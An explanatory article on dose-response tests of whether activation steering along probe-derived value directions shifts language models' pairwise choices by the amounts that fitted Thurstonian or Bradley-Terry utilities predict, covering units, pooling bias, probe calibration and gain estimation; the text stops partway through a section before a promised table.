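# Dose-response tests of whether steering shifts language model choices as fitted utilities predict

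## What are fitted utilities and value directions?

Researchers can ask a large language model to choose between two options, such as two tasks or two possible states of the world, and repeat this for many pairs. The choices are often consistent enough that researchers can reproduce them by assigning each option one number, called its fitted utility. The larger the gap between two options' utilities, the more reliably the model picks the higher one. The term "utility" comes from economics, but here it only summarizes choices and does not imply that the model wants or feels anything.

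A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations. In some models, a single direction in the space of activations, called a value direction, predicts an option's fitted utility. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs can change which option the model picks. Because fitted utilities have a definite numerical relation to choice rates, they can be used to predict how far the choices should shift. A dose-response test compares that prediction with the observed shift at several steering strengths. Published experiments include parts of this test, but none so far has compared observed shifts with shifts computed from fitted utilities.

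### Collecting the choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, introduced the procedure that most later work on language models follows. They assembled 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed the model two at a time. Each prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which lets the answer vary between runs. They also swapped the two options and asked again. An option's choice rate for that pair is the share of all these trials in which the model picks it.

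Swapping the order of the options matters because models sometimes answer by position. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as how the model expresses indifference when the prompt forbids a tie. Averaging over the two orders turns it into a choice rate of 50%. Across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted new choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging.

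Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used tasks instead of outcomes. The model had to pick one of two tasks and carry it out, so its choice showed in what it did and not only in a letter it printed. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 prompts, including real user queries, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Refusals complicate this method. In an earlier post on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg reported refusal rates of about 35% on harmful requests in a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, and suspected that the refusals were distorting the utilities for those tasks.

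The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios with ten queries each, or 102,960 model calls in total. With 500 options there are 124,750 pairs, so researchers usually query only a sample. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random set of pairs, fit provisional utilities, and then query more pairs, choosing options that have similar utilities and have been in few comparisons so far.

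### From choice rates to utilities

Two old statistical models turn choice rates into numbers. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, to describe how people judge one stimulus against another. In a Thurstonian model each option has an average utility μ, but its momentary utility varies around that average from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On any given trial the option with the higher momentary utility wins. If the two options vary independently, the probability of choosing A over B is

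P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / s), where s = √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The quantity s is the combined noise of the two options. The formula gives 50% when the averages are equal and 84% when they differ by one s. Applying the inverse of Φ to a choice rate recovers the utility difference in units of s. Statisticians call this rescaled rate a probit.

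The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, replaces the normal curve with the logistic one. Its usual form is

log[P / (1 − P)] = u(A) − u(B), where P is the probability of choosing A over B.

The left-hand side is the log-odds, or logit, of the choice. Both models are cases of one formula, in which the choice probability is a fixed S-shaped function of the difference between two worths (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*).

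Suppose a model picks A over B on 73% of trials and B over C on 73%. The odds of A over B are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and their natural logarithm is close to 1. So A sits about one unit above B on the Bradley-Terry scale, and B about one unit above C. The difference between A and C is then about 2, which corresponds to odds of about 7.3 to 1 and a choice rate of 88%. The fit predicts this rate without any trials comparing A and C, so such trials can test it. If the model chose A over C on 60% of trials, no three utilities would reproduce all three rates.

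The Thurstonian model with equal noise gives 89% for the same pair. Differences of that size rarely matter, and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the two models' estimates as nearly identical. The difference matters more at the extremes, where strong steering pushes choice rates. For two options four such steps apart, Bradley-Terry predicts 98.2% and the Thurstonian model 99.3%, so the expected share of contrary choices is more than twice as large under Bradley-Terry.

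Unequal noise has larger effects, because the same choice rate can then reflect different gaps in utility. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in rising order of quality. B and C each have 1.5 times the spread of the specimen below. Judges would prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, yet the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate spread, σ, for every option, so in their model a given change in utility shifts the choice rate less for noisier pairs.

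Position effects produce a similar flattening, and averaging over orders does not remove it. Suppose two options differ by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's score. The better option wins 98% of trials when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, compared with the 73% that the utilities alone would give, so utilities fitted to averaged rates would make the two options look nearly tied. One remedy is to add a term for position to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate it along with the utilities. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) did something comparable in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, adding a term to their Bradley-Terry model for questions whose wording favours one of the two values at stake.

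### The zero point and the unit

Pairwise choices do not determine where zero lies on the utility scale. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, and so the predictions too, as Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) note in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. Analysts set the zero by convention, either making all the utilities sum to zero or setting one option's utility to zero. A fitted utility of −2 therefore does not mean the model is averse to the option. Cattelan observes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

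This doesn't affect a test of shifts in choice rates, since only utility differences enter the formula. The unit needs more care, because doubling every μ and every σ in the Thurstonian formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to choose the unit's size. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets σ to 1 for every option, which makes s equal to √2. Gilg's earlier post uses Φ(μ(A) − μ(B)), which sets s itself to 1. A choice rate of 73% corresponds to a utility difference of 0.87 under the first convention and 0.61 under the second. Anyone who combined utilities from one fit with the other formula would get every predicted shift wrong by a factor of 1.4, and could mistake the error for a fact about the model.

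The unit of Bradley-Terry utilities is also a convention, even though a difference of 1 always means one unit of log-odds. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* points out that logit models contain a scale factor that the data cannot identify and that users normally set to 1. In language models, the sampling temperature changes this scale. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds between two answer tokens in any given prompt, so utilities fitted at one temperature overstate or understate choice rates at another. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average utilities they fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, but this does not show that the scale stayed the same, because halving every utility in one set would leave the correlation unchanged.

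Stretching the scale of fitted utilities doesn't matter for most purposes, because it doesn't change how a model ranks options or how that ranking compares with another model's. For this reason, Gilg and colleagues standardise each set of utilities before comparing the profiles of different personas. A dose-response test predicts an amount in probits or log-odds, so it can standardise utilities only if it keeps track of the conversion.

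### How well the utilities fit

Researchers usually check fitted utilities by their held-out accuracy. They fit the utilities to some of the pairs, then count in how many of the remaining pairs the model more often chooses the option with the higher utility. Mazeika and colleagues applied this check to 23 models and found that accuracy rose steadily with model size. Preference cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% in the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven more recent models in four domains, from animal species to public policies. Accuracy averaged 94.4% over the 28 fits, and the lowest was 88.9%.

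Held-out accuracy measures only whether the utilities predict the correct side of 50% for each choice rate, so these figures are limited evidence that the utilities are good enough for a numerical test. In the worked example, utilities that predicted 55%, 55% and 60% for the three pairs would score as perfectly accurate, though the true rates were 73%, 73% and 88%. A dose-response test needs the spacing of the utilities to be right as well as their order, and checking this requires comparing predicted and observed rates on new pairs.

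The spacing between fitted utilities is least reliable where the model chooses most consistently. If an option wins every comparison it enters, its best-fitting utility is infinite, because a higher number always fits slightly better. Analysts then have to add a penalty or another constraint to keep it finite. Large language models are often this consistent. Pairs with intermediate choice rates provide most of the information about the distance between utilities, which is a reason to use close pairs both for fitting, as the adaptive procedure does, and for the steering test.

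High accuracy also doesn't show that fitted utilities predict behavior outside the choice format. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. They varied whether that outcome ranked high or low in the model's own fitted utilities. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain request to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. So the utilities describe how a model chooses when someone asks it to choose, and a test that steers those same choices uses the utilities where they are known to be accurate.

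### Probes and value directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector of numbers. The vector passes through dozens of layers. Each layer computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google with 62 layers, the residual stream holds 5,376 numbers for every token. Gilg and colleagues looked for utility in these activations.

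Their instrument was a linear probe, a formula that reads a quantity off the activations by weighted addition:

û = w·x + b.

Here x is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and û is the probe's estimate of the option's fitted utility. Training the probe finds the w and b that bring û close to the fitted utilities over many options. Gilg and colleagues trained on 4,000 tasks, tuned on another 1,000, and used 1,000 more for the final check. Each prompt contained one task and no choice, and they took x from the marker that closes the user's turn. The probe therefore scores each task separately, and the difference between two scores serves as a prediction of which task the model would pick.

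In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 on tasks outside the training set. The correlation was still 0.83 on topics left out of the probe's training, which suggests that the probe was not mainly recognising topics the model tends to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility, and in larger models these probes came close to matching the utilities fitted directly to choices.

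A probe approximates the fitted utilities, which themselves approximate the choices. In Gilg's earlier post, the probe's accuracy on individual pairs was 77%, against a ceiling of about 87% due to the utilities' imperfect fit to the choices. The training method can also distort the unit. Gilg and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise and tends to shrink the estimates towards their average. A probe may rank tasks very well while its scores span too narrow a range, and the correlation would not reveal this. Before using û to predict choice rates, one would want to check on new tasks that a difference of 1 in û goes with a difference of 1 in fitted utility.

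The weight vector w is the value direction, which Gilg and colleagues call a preference vector. The probe's estimate rises as x moves along w and does not change as x moves perpendicular to w. This does not show that the model uses w when it chooses, because a probe can pick up anything that correlates with utility. Gilg and colleagues found several mutually perpendicular directions that predicted utilities on familiar kinds of task.

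### Steering

Researchers test whether a direction affects choices by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations at a chosen layer and set of tokens while the model runs. The later layers then compute with the altered values, while the model's weights and the prompt stay the same. In a choice between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues add the value direction at the tokens describing one task and subtract it at the tokens describing the other, which is called contrastive steering.

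The dose is the size of the added vector. Gilg and colleagues state it as a fraction of the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, so a dose of 0.03 adds a vector 3% as long as a typical activation. This makes doses comparable across layers and helps identify those that break the model. They report only doses up to 0.06 in either direction because the model's text became less coherent beyond that. The dose can also be stated in utility units, since adding a known vector to x changes û by a known amount, and only this measure connects the intervention to the utility model.

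The dose-response test fits utilities to a model's pairwise choices and finds a direction in the model's activations that predicts those utilities. It then uses the utility model to compute how far each of several doses of the direction should move the choice rates, and only afterward adds the direction at those doses. The direction passes if the observed rates move by the computed amounts and random directions of the same length, added in the same place, do not produce those shifts.

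## How far should choice rates move if the direction carries utility?

### The predicted shift

The predicted shift follows from the definitions of the probe and the utility model, so a researcher can calculate it before steering anything. Since the probe's estimate is û = w·x + b, with w the value direction, adding a vector δ to the activation x changes it by

w·(x + δ) + b − (w·x + b) = w·δ.

This amount, called d below, does not depend on x. If δ points along w, d is the length of δ times the length of w. Suppose, for example, that activation vectors at the chosen layer have an average length of 1,000 and that w has a length of 0.01. A dose of 0.025 then adds a vector of length 25, and d is 0.25.

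Contrastive steering with δ raises the estimate for option A by d and lowers the estimate for option B by d, so the difference between them grows by 2d. Let P be the unsteered rate of choosing A over B and P′ the steered rate. The Thurstonian model then gives

probit P′ = probit P + 2d/s,

where s is the combined noise of the two options, and the Bradley-Terry model gives

logit P′ = logit P + 2d.

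The utilities of A and B no longer appear in either equation. An experimenter can measure P directly and needs the fitted utilities only because they set the unit in which the probe gives d. That unit and s have to come from the same fit. For example, a d of 0.25 predicts a contrastive shift of 0.35 probits if σ is 1 for every option, but 0.5 probits if s is 1.

Under the same equations, adding δ at A's tokens alone should shift the probit by d/s, half the shift from contrastive steering. Adding δ at both options' tokens should leave the choice rate unchanged, because the rate depends only on the difference in utility between the options.

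Steering an option up by d necessarily changes the probe's estimate, but it may not change the model's choices. The hypothesis is that the later layers respond to an added d as they would to a natural utility difference of d. If they do, the model should choose the steered option over each rival as often as it would choose an unsteered option whose fitted utility is d higher.

With s = 1 and d = 0.25, contrastive steering should move every pair by 0.5 probits. The resulting change in the choice rate depends on where the pair starts:

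| Unsteered rate of choosing A | Probit | After a push towards A | After a push away from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 69% | 0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| 84% | 1.0 | 93% | 69% |
| 97.7% | 2.0 | 99.4% | 93% |

A push towards A raises its choice rate by 15 percentage points in the pair that starts at 69% and by fewer than 2 points in the pair that starts at 97.7%, even though utility shifts equally in both. A small change in a lopsided pair is therefore poor evidence that steering failed. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in an experiment on whether Qwen3-4B writes "men and women" or "women and men". In Japanese and Chinese, the model's probability for the first order was almost exactly 1, and steering produced little visible change.

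General theories of steering lead to equations of the same form. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence about which persona or concept applies, and steering as a change in the model's prior belief. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing evidence are the prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence, so a given change in the prior shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt.

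Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, add a term for damage. In their model the log-odds of an answer that expresses a concept, against one that expresses its opposite, are

(ω·h + αm)·D(m) + b, with α = ω·Δh.

Here h is the unsteered activation, Δh is the steering vector, m is its multiplier and ω is the direction that carries the preference. D(m) is close to 1 for small doses and falls towards 0 as steering pushes activations outside their normal region. While D stays near 1, the log-odds change by αm, which corresponds to 2d above. Both theories concern one concept in one activation. To apply them to a comparison of two options, we must also assume that the model holds a separate value for each option and subtracts one from the other.

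### Sign, shape and size

The weakest prediction is the sign of the shift. Pushing A up and B down should make the model choose A more often, and reversing the push should do the opposite. Any direction that makes an option more attractive, more noticeable or easier to act on would produce the same result, so the sign alone hardly tests the utility model.

A stronger prediction is that pairs with the same noise should all shift by the same number of probits, in proportion to the dose. Reversing the push should reverse the shift without changing its size. If the fit gives each option its own spread, as Mazeika and colleagues' fit does, noisier pairs should shift less. For example, a push that moves a pair with s = 1 by 0.5 probits should move a pair with s = 2 by 0.25.

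Plotting each pair's steered probit against its unsteered probit would show whether the shifts are equal. Pairs with equal noise should lie on a line of slope 1, raised by 2d/s. Suppose steering also damages the computation, multiplying both the original preference and the push by 0.8, as in the formula of Xu and colleagues. The pair at 69% would then move to 79% instead of 84%. The pair at 97.7% would not move, because its probit would stay at 0.8 × (2 + 0.5) = 2. The line would have a slope of 0.8, and an analyst who looked only at the average change could mistake this damage for a weak effect of the direction.

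The strongest claim is that steering shifts choices by as much as the fitted utilities predict. This means a gain of 1, where gain is the observed shift in probits or log-odds divided by the predicted shift. At a gain of 0.5, the added vector moves choices half as far as a natural utility difference of the same size on the probe's scale. A gain of 3 contradicts the claim as much as a gain of 0.3 does, even though the steering is more powerful.

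Gain in this sense differs from other ratios that steering researchers also call gain. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, examines the ratio of steering's effect when a model works as an agent with tools to its effect in single-turn chat. The ratio changed with the dose in four of the five cases he could score. In Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, so depending on the dose, steering appeared either to barely work in agents or to work slightly better there than in chat. Part of this variation arises because he measures effects as changes in rates, which shrink near 0% and 100% even when the underlying effect stays the same. Measuring gain in probits removes that source of variation if the Thurstonian model holds, but only measurements at several doses can show that the gain is constant. To fit a curve, Pinto requires at least five doses that span a factor of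 four or more and lie on both sides of the dose that produces half the maximum effect.

Some researchers express the size of a steering effect in money or prizes. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, offered Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens (the game's currency) for certain and an even chance of winning a larger prize. They varied the prize and recorded the switching point, the prize at which the model took the gamble half the time. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, asked Qwen3-32B to advise on payments now or later. On average, the model was indifferent when the later payment was 2.67 times the earlier one. Steering towards the short term at the largest dose raised that ratio to 8.34, and the same dose towards the long term lowered it to 1.12.

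Such measures are easy to understand, but they cannot replace the shift in probits. Mráz and Shenk found that the indifference ratios under the two opposite doses differed by a factor of 4.9 at the median delay and by a factor of more than 56 at a delay of ten years. Steering may have affected utility more at long delays. Alternatively, a given increase in the later payment may change the model's choices less at long delays, so that more money is needed to offset the same steering effect. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how steeply choices respond to the amount of money at each delay.

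### Why pooled curves mislead

Researchers usually report steering as a single curve showing how often, across all pairs, the model chose the option they steered towards. Gilg and colleagues did this for 150 pairs of tasks, running each pair in both orders and steering towards each task in turn. With this design, the pooled rate is 50% at zero dose even if the model strongly prefers one task in most pairs, because those preferences cancel out.

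The cancellation flattens the curve. Suppose that the pairs' unsteered probits follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and that steering adds the same shift D to each. On a given trial the model chooses the favoured option if the pair's baseline, plus D, plus the noise of that trial, comes out above zero. The baseline contributes a variance of τ² and the noise a variance of 1, so the pooled choice rate is

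Φ(D / √(1 + τ²)).

With D = 1 and τ = 2, the pooled rate is 67%, whereas an indifferent pair would reach 84%. An analyst who treated the pooled curve as a single pair's would infer a shift of 0.45 and report a gain of 0.45, although every pair had a gain of 1. Another lab using pairs closer in utility would find a higher gain in the same model at the same dose.

Statisticians know this effect from grouped data. *Explaining the Decline of Child Mortality in 44 Developing Countries* (2020) uses a probit model in which clusters of households differ in their underlying risk. Averaging over the clusters gives another probit model, with coefficients divided by √(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation between clusters. *A Transformation Perspective on Marginal and Conditional Models* (2019) gives the same reduction for a wider family of models in which groups differ only in their starting level.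 A logistic curve, which a Bradley-Terry analysis uses, keeps its form after averaging if the starting levels follow the bridge distribution, according to *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016).

An analyst could try to undo the flattening by estimating τ and multiplying. This works only if the baselines are close to normally distributed and all pairs have the same noise. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) points out that an average of Thurstonian choice rates with different means and variances need not itself be Thurstonian.

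Pooling can also make the utility model appear to fit when it doesn't. If each pair switches from always B to always A, but at a different dose, the pooled curve still rises in a smooth S much like the one the model predicts, even though no single pair follows that curve.

Choosing close pairs reduces the flattening. For the steering experiment in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg selected 300 pairs in which the unsteered model picked the first task between 20% and 80% of the time. If these rates are spread evenly over that range, τ is about 0.46, and pooling lowers the apparent gain by about 9%. Some pairs will have landed in the range by chance, so a test of gain would need fresh unsteered trials for its baselines.

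Averaging over the two presentation orders is a simple form of pooling. With a utility difference of 1 and a bonus of 3 for being listed first, as in the earlier example, the better option's average rate is 55%. If steering adds exactly 1 to the log-odds in each order, the average rises to 63%, a shift of only 0.33 in log-odds. A researcher who fitted the utilities with a position term but averaged the steered rates would therefore estimate a gain of a third instead of the true value of 1. Analysing the two orders separately, or including the same position term in both the fit and the test, avoids this error.

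### Working out the dose in utility units

A dose given as a share of the activation norm does not show how large the steering vector is compared with the differences the model normally represents. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from models that assign diagnoses to medical notes. At the steered layer, the typical contrast between two chapters of diagnoses had a length of 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B. A vector long enough to steer the Qwen model was only 0.02 times as long as the typical contrast in Gemma, where it changed 13 of 1,624 answers, against 12 for a random vector. A vector 0.55 times as long as the typical contrast changed 118 answers in Gemma and raised the share of correct chapters by about 1.2 percentage points. The paper recommends reporting how many answers changed at all, so that readers can distinguish a dose that was too small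 from a direction that has no effect.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scales each direction so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without a behaviour exactly onto the average activation with it. This makes doses comparable across directions and layers. For a test of gain, the natural unit is a difference in fitted utility, and it is sensible to keep d within the differences found among real options. A larger d would represent an option better than any the model has been shown, and the fit gives little basis for predicting how the model would treat such an option.

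The formula d = w·δ gives the dose in utility units only if w has the right length and applies where the steering acts. Published experiments leave both conditions in doubt. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe at the closing token of single-task prompts but steered at the task tokens of two-task prompts. A one-unit difference in the probe's estimate at the closing token may correspond to a larger or smaller difference at the task tokens or in a two-task prompt. In Gemma, a probe trained on the average of the task tokens was visibly less accurate than one trained at the end of the turn.

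The size of the push may also depend on how many tokens are steered. Contrastive steering adds δ at every token of a task, and later tokens gather information from all of them. If the model effectively averages over the task's tokens, the total push is d however long the task is. If the contributions add up, a 200-word task receives a much larger push than a ten-word task. The definitions of û and w don't settle which is right, but a researcher could check whether the gain rises with the length of the task description.

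Training the probe can make w too short or too long. Ridge regression tends to make it too short, which makes the predicted shift too small and the gain too large. Noise in the utilities has the opposite effect. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* estimates utilities from about 15 comparisons per task, so w will partly reflect sampling noise. The components of w that come from this noise increase its length, and therefore d, but don't affect the model's choices. If they made up a fifth of the squared length of w and were perpendicular to the rest, the gain would be 0.8 in a model that otherwise behaved exactly as predicted.

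The correlation between the probe's estimates and the fitted utilities cannot reveal these errors. That correlation stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 when Gilg and colleagues varied the strength of the ridge penalty more than twentyfold. *Stories in Space* (2026), which used probes to track a model's beliefs about concepts such as happiness and sadness through a story, found that its probes' predictions were miscalibrated at first. A calibration check would expose such errors by regressing fitted utility on the probe's estimate for new tasks, where the slope should be 1.

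A units error can also occur before any of this. Gilg's earlier post standardised the activations before training the probe, giving each component a mean of zero and a variance of one. The probe's weights therefore apply to standardised activations. To use them with a vector added to the raw activations, one has to divide each weight by its component's standard deviation.

An experimenter can measure how steering changes the probe's readout instead of relying on the formula alone. This involves running the prompt with and without the added vector, applying a probe at a later layer or token in both runs, and taking the difference for each option. The predicted shift is the change in A's readout minus the change in B's, divided by s. Reading the probe where δ was added would be uninformative, because the estimate there changes by d automatically. The probe should also be fitted on two-option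 prompts, so that its scale is known in the setting where the model chooses.

The timing of the readout also matters. Fan and colleagues re-read their probe after steering, but on the prompt together with the model's response. That text already contained the choice, and scores were higher on trials with a risky choice than on trials with a safe one. Such a readout partly records the decision it is supposed to predict. Reading the probe at the end of the options, before the answer begins, reduces this problem but may not remove it, since the choice may already be determined by then.

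A measured readout can distinguish steering that failed to move the activations from steering that moved them without affecting behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how a model's manner drifts over long coding sessions, reports a clear case of the second in Qwen3-32B. Larger doses moved the activations steadily back towards the cluster associated with the trained assistant persona, but a judge's score of the model's visible behaviour did not recover, and the correlation between the two was −0.80. That experiment did not involve choices or utilities, but a dose-response test with the same pattern would yield a gain of zero or less, and the readout could be used to rule out too small a dose as the explanation.

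### Estimating the gain

A test of gain should give each pair its own baseline. Write D for the predicted shift, which is 2d/s for a push towards A and −2d/s for a push away from it. For pair i at a given dose,

probit P = aᵢ + gᵢ·D,

where aᵢ is the pair's unsteered probit and gᵢ is its gain. The regression estimates both from the counts of choices at each dose. Leaving aᵢ free keeps errors in the fitted utilities of the two options from distorting the gain. The average of the gᵢ measures the size of the effect, and their spread shows whether pairs respond alike. An average gain of 1 made up of some pairs at 0 and others at 2 would not be a match.

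Psychologists use the same kind of model when several people each make many comparisons, and the people in their studies correspond to pairs of options in steering tests. *Speed Overestimation of the Moving Away Object* asked participants which of two moving squares was faster, and fitted a probit regression in which both the starting level and the slope could differ from person to person. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* warns that an ordinary regression on the pooled trials gives invalid standard errors, because it treats differences between people as if they were noise within one person. It says the analyst can instead fit each person separately and then combine the estimates, or fit one model that allows for both sources of variation.

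*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) takes the separate-fits approach with language models. For each prompt, it estimates how much a behaviour score changes with dose. It then averages these slopes and judges the average by how much the slopes vary between prompts. It also tests whether a curve fits better than a straight line, and finds only minor departures from linearity within its chosen range of doses. A test of gain needs this check too, because a straight line fitted to a curved response can have a slope of 1 by accident.

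Pairs that share an option are not independent, because an unusual task affects every pair it appears in. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* handles this in its analysis of preferences by resampling items instead of individual comparisons. It draws a new set of items 1,000 times, refits the utilities each time, and checks how much the results vary. A steering test could resample tasks the same way.

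A dose that drives nearly every choice one way gives strong evidence about the sign of the effect but only an imprecise estimate of its size, and therefore of the gain. With n trials, the standard error of a probit is approximately √(P(1 − P)/n)/φ, where φ is the height of the normal curve at that probit. With 100 trials, this is 0.13 probits at a rate of 50% and 0.15 at 84%, but 0.37 at 99%. At a true rate of 99%, there is also a 37% chance that the model will choose the same option in all 100 trials, which would make the estimated probit infinite.

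Occasional random answers make saturated pairs even less reliable for estimating gain. Suppose a model picks at random on 2% of both steered and unsteered trials. In the worked example, the pair at 69% would then show a shift of 0.48 probits instead of 0.5, an error of 3%. The pair at 97.7% would show a shift of 0.29 probits and an apparent gain of 0.59. If steering caused the random answers, so that they occurred only in steered trials, the second pair's apparent gain would be 0.28.

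Close pairs require a manageable number of trials. For an indifferent pair with s = 1 and d = 0.25, the predicted rates of choosing A are 69% with the push towards A and 31% with the push away from it, a difference of one probit. With 100 trials in each direction, the standard error of the estimated gain is 0.19. If all pairs have the same gain, using 14 of them reduces the standard error to 0.05. If the true gains vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3, reaching 0.05 takes about 50 pairs.

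When the answer is a single word or letter, sampling may be unnecessary. Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model's output layer, which gives the log-odds for each prompt without sampling error. This method can also measure preferences in pairs where the model almost always picks the same option, but it doesn't correct for damage from large doses. It is less suitable for models that reason at length before answering, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning the model happened to produce.

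Failing to find a significant difference from 1 does not establish a match, because a small experiment might give a confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.6 for the gain, which includes both the full predicted effect and half of it. An equivalence test requires positive evidence of a match. The researcher chooses which gains would count, say 0.8 to 1.25, and claims a match only if the whole confidence interval falls inside that range. The limits are a matter of judgement, so they have to be set before the results are known.

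The interval must include the uncertainty in d. If the length of w has a standard error of 10%, the gain has a standard error of at least 10%, no matter how many steering trials there are. A 95% interval then runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 before adding sampling error, which is almost the whole range in the example. For a strict test, calibrating the probe may therefore matter more than collecting further choices.

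The steered pairs should also be new, with one set of tasks used to fit the utilities and train the probe, a second to choose the layer and check the calibration, and a third only for steering. The split should be by task rather than by pair, because a task that appears in two sets carries information between them. Gilg and colleagues chose their layer on 50 pairs and measured the effect on 150 others, but two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first set. They also chose the largest dose in their figures after seeing the results, and they describe the range as exploratory. These overlaps matter little for showing that steering has a large effect, but they would matter more for a claim that the effect has a particular size.

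Each layer yields its own gain, because the length of w, the typical length of the activations and the model's response all differ between layers. If 20 layers had gains scattered between 0.2 and 3, one would probably be close to 1. A researcher who picked that layer and reported a match would have unknowingly fitted the gain by choosing the layer.

### What a freely fitted gain gives away

Most steering research estimates the strength of the effect from the behaviour itself. Fan and colleagues chose a target switching point for the gamble, tried a coarse grid of doses, and then narrowed the dose until the model's switching point came within a set tolerance of the target. This is a reasonable way to simulate a person with a given attitude to risk, but it cannot test a prediction of the effect's size, because the search makes the result match the target wherever the target is reachable.

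*Persona Dosing* (2026) uses half of its questions to fit a rising curve that relates steering strength to the strength of a personality trait. It then uses the curve to choose a steering strength for each target score and measures the trait on the other half. A good result shows that the response carries over to new questions, but not that anyone could have predicted it from the model's geometry, because the curve was fitted to steering results.

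The two theoretical papers also estimate the size of the shift from the data. Bigelow and colleagues fit a slope for the steering strength along with the other constants of their model. Their predictions for doses left out of the fit have a correlation of 0.98 with the observed behaviour. In the formula of Xu and colleagues, α stands for ω·Δh and could be calculated from a known ω, but in their experiments they estimate it from the observed log-odds, together with the constants of the decay term. Their close fits support the form of the curve but do not show whether an α calculated in advance would have been correct.

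Fitting one gain to all the data for a value direction would still leave the pattern of shifts to test. The shifts would have to be equal across pairs, proportional to the dose and symmetric, and noisier pairs would have to move less. But the test could no longer distinguish a direction that carries utility in the fitted unit from any other direction that adds a constant to the log-odds. For example, a direction that marked an option as "the one to pick", regardless of how much better it is, could pass with a gain of 0.2 or 5.

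When the token mismatch makes d too uncertain to predict outright, the researcher can estimate the gain once, on one set of pairs, and apply it unchanged to conditions not used in the estimate, such as other topics, pairs with a different amount of noise, or steering of one option alone. The gain corrects for a fixed error in the length of w, but results from the new conditions can still contradict the utility model. For example, if contrastive steering gave a fitted gain of 0.6, steering A alone should shift the probit by 0.6·d/s. A shift of twice that amount, or no shift, would count against the model.

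## Why would a numerical match say more than a shift in the expected direction?

Steering can make a model choose the favoured option more often for reasons unrelated to how much the model values it. The added vector might promote a particular answer letter, make the model's choices more or less consistent, or damage its computation. Each changes choice rates differently across pairs and presentation orders, but any of them can produce the expected shift in part of the data.

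### Four explanations and what they predict

If the steering vector changes the values the model compares, a predicted contrastive shift of 0.5 probits towards A should appear in every pair with the same noise level, regardless of which option the prompt lists first.

A vector that promotes the letter of the first slot can also add a constant to the log-odds. If the experimenter always lists A first, this looks exactly like a rise in A's value. The experimenter can separate the two explanations by listing A second and applying the vector at A's new position. The vector will still favour A if it raises A's value, but will favour B if it promotes the first slot.

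A steering vector can also change the noise in the model's choices without favouring either option. Cutting the noise scale s by a third multiplies every probit by 1.5, which makes existing preferences more pronounced and leaves indifferent pairs at 50%. If the vector damages the model, the probits shrink towards zero, and with enough damage the model chooses at random.

The table shows how often the model would choose A under each explanation, for three pairs with different unsteered rates:

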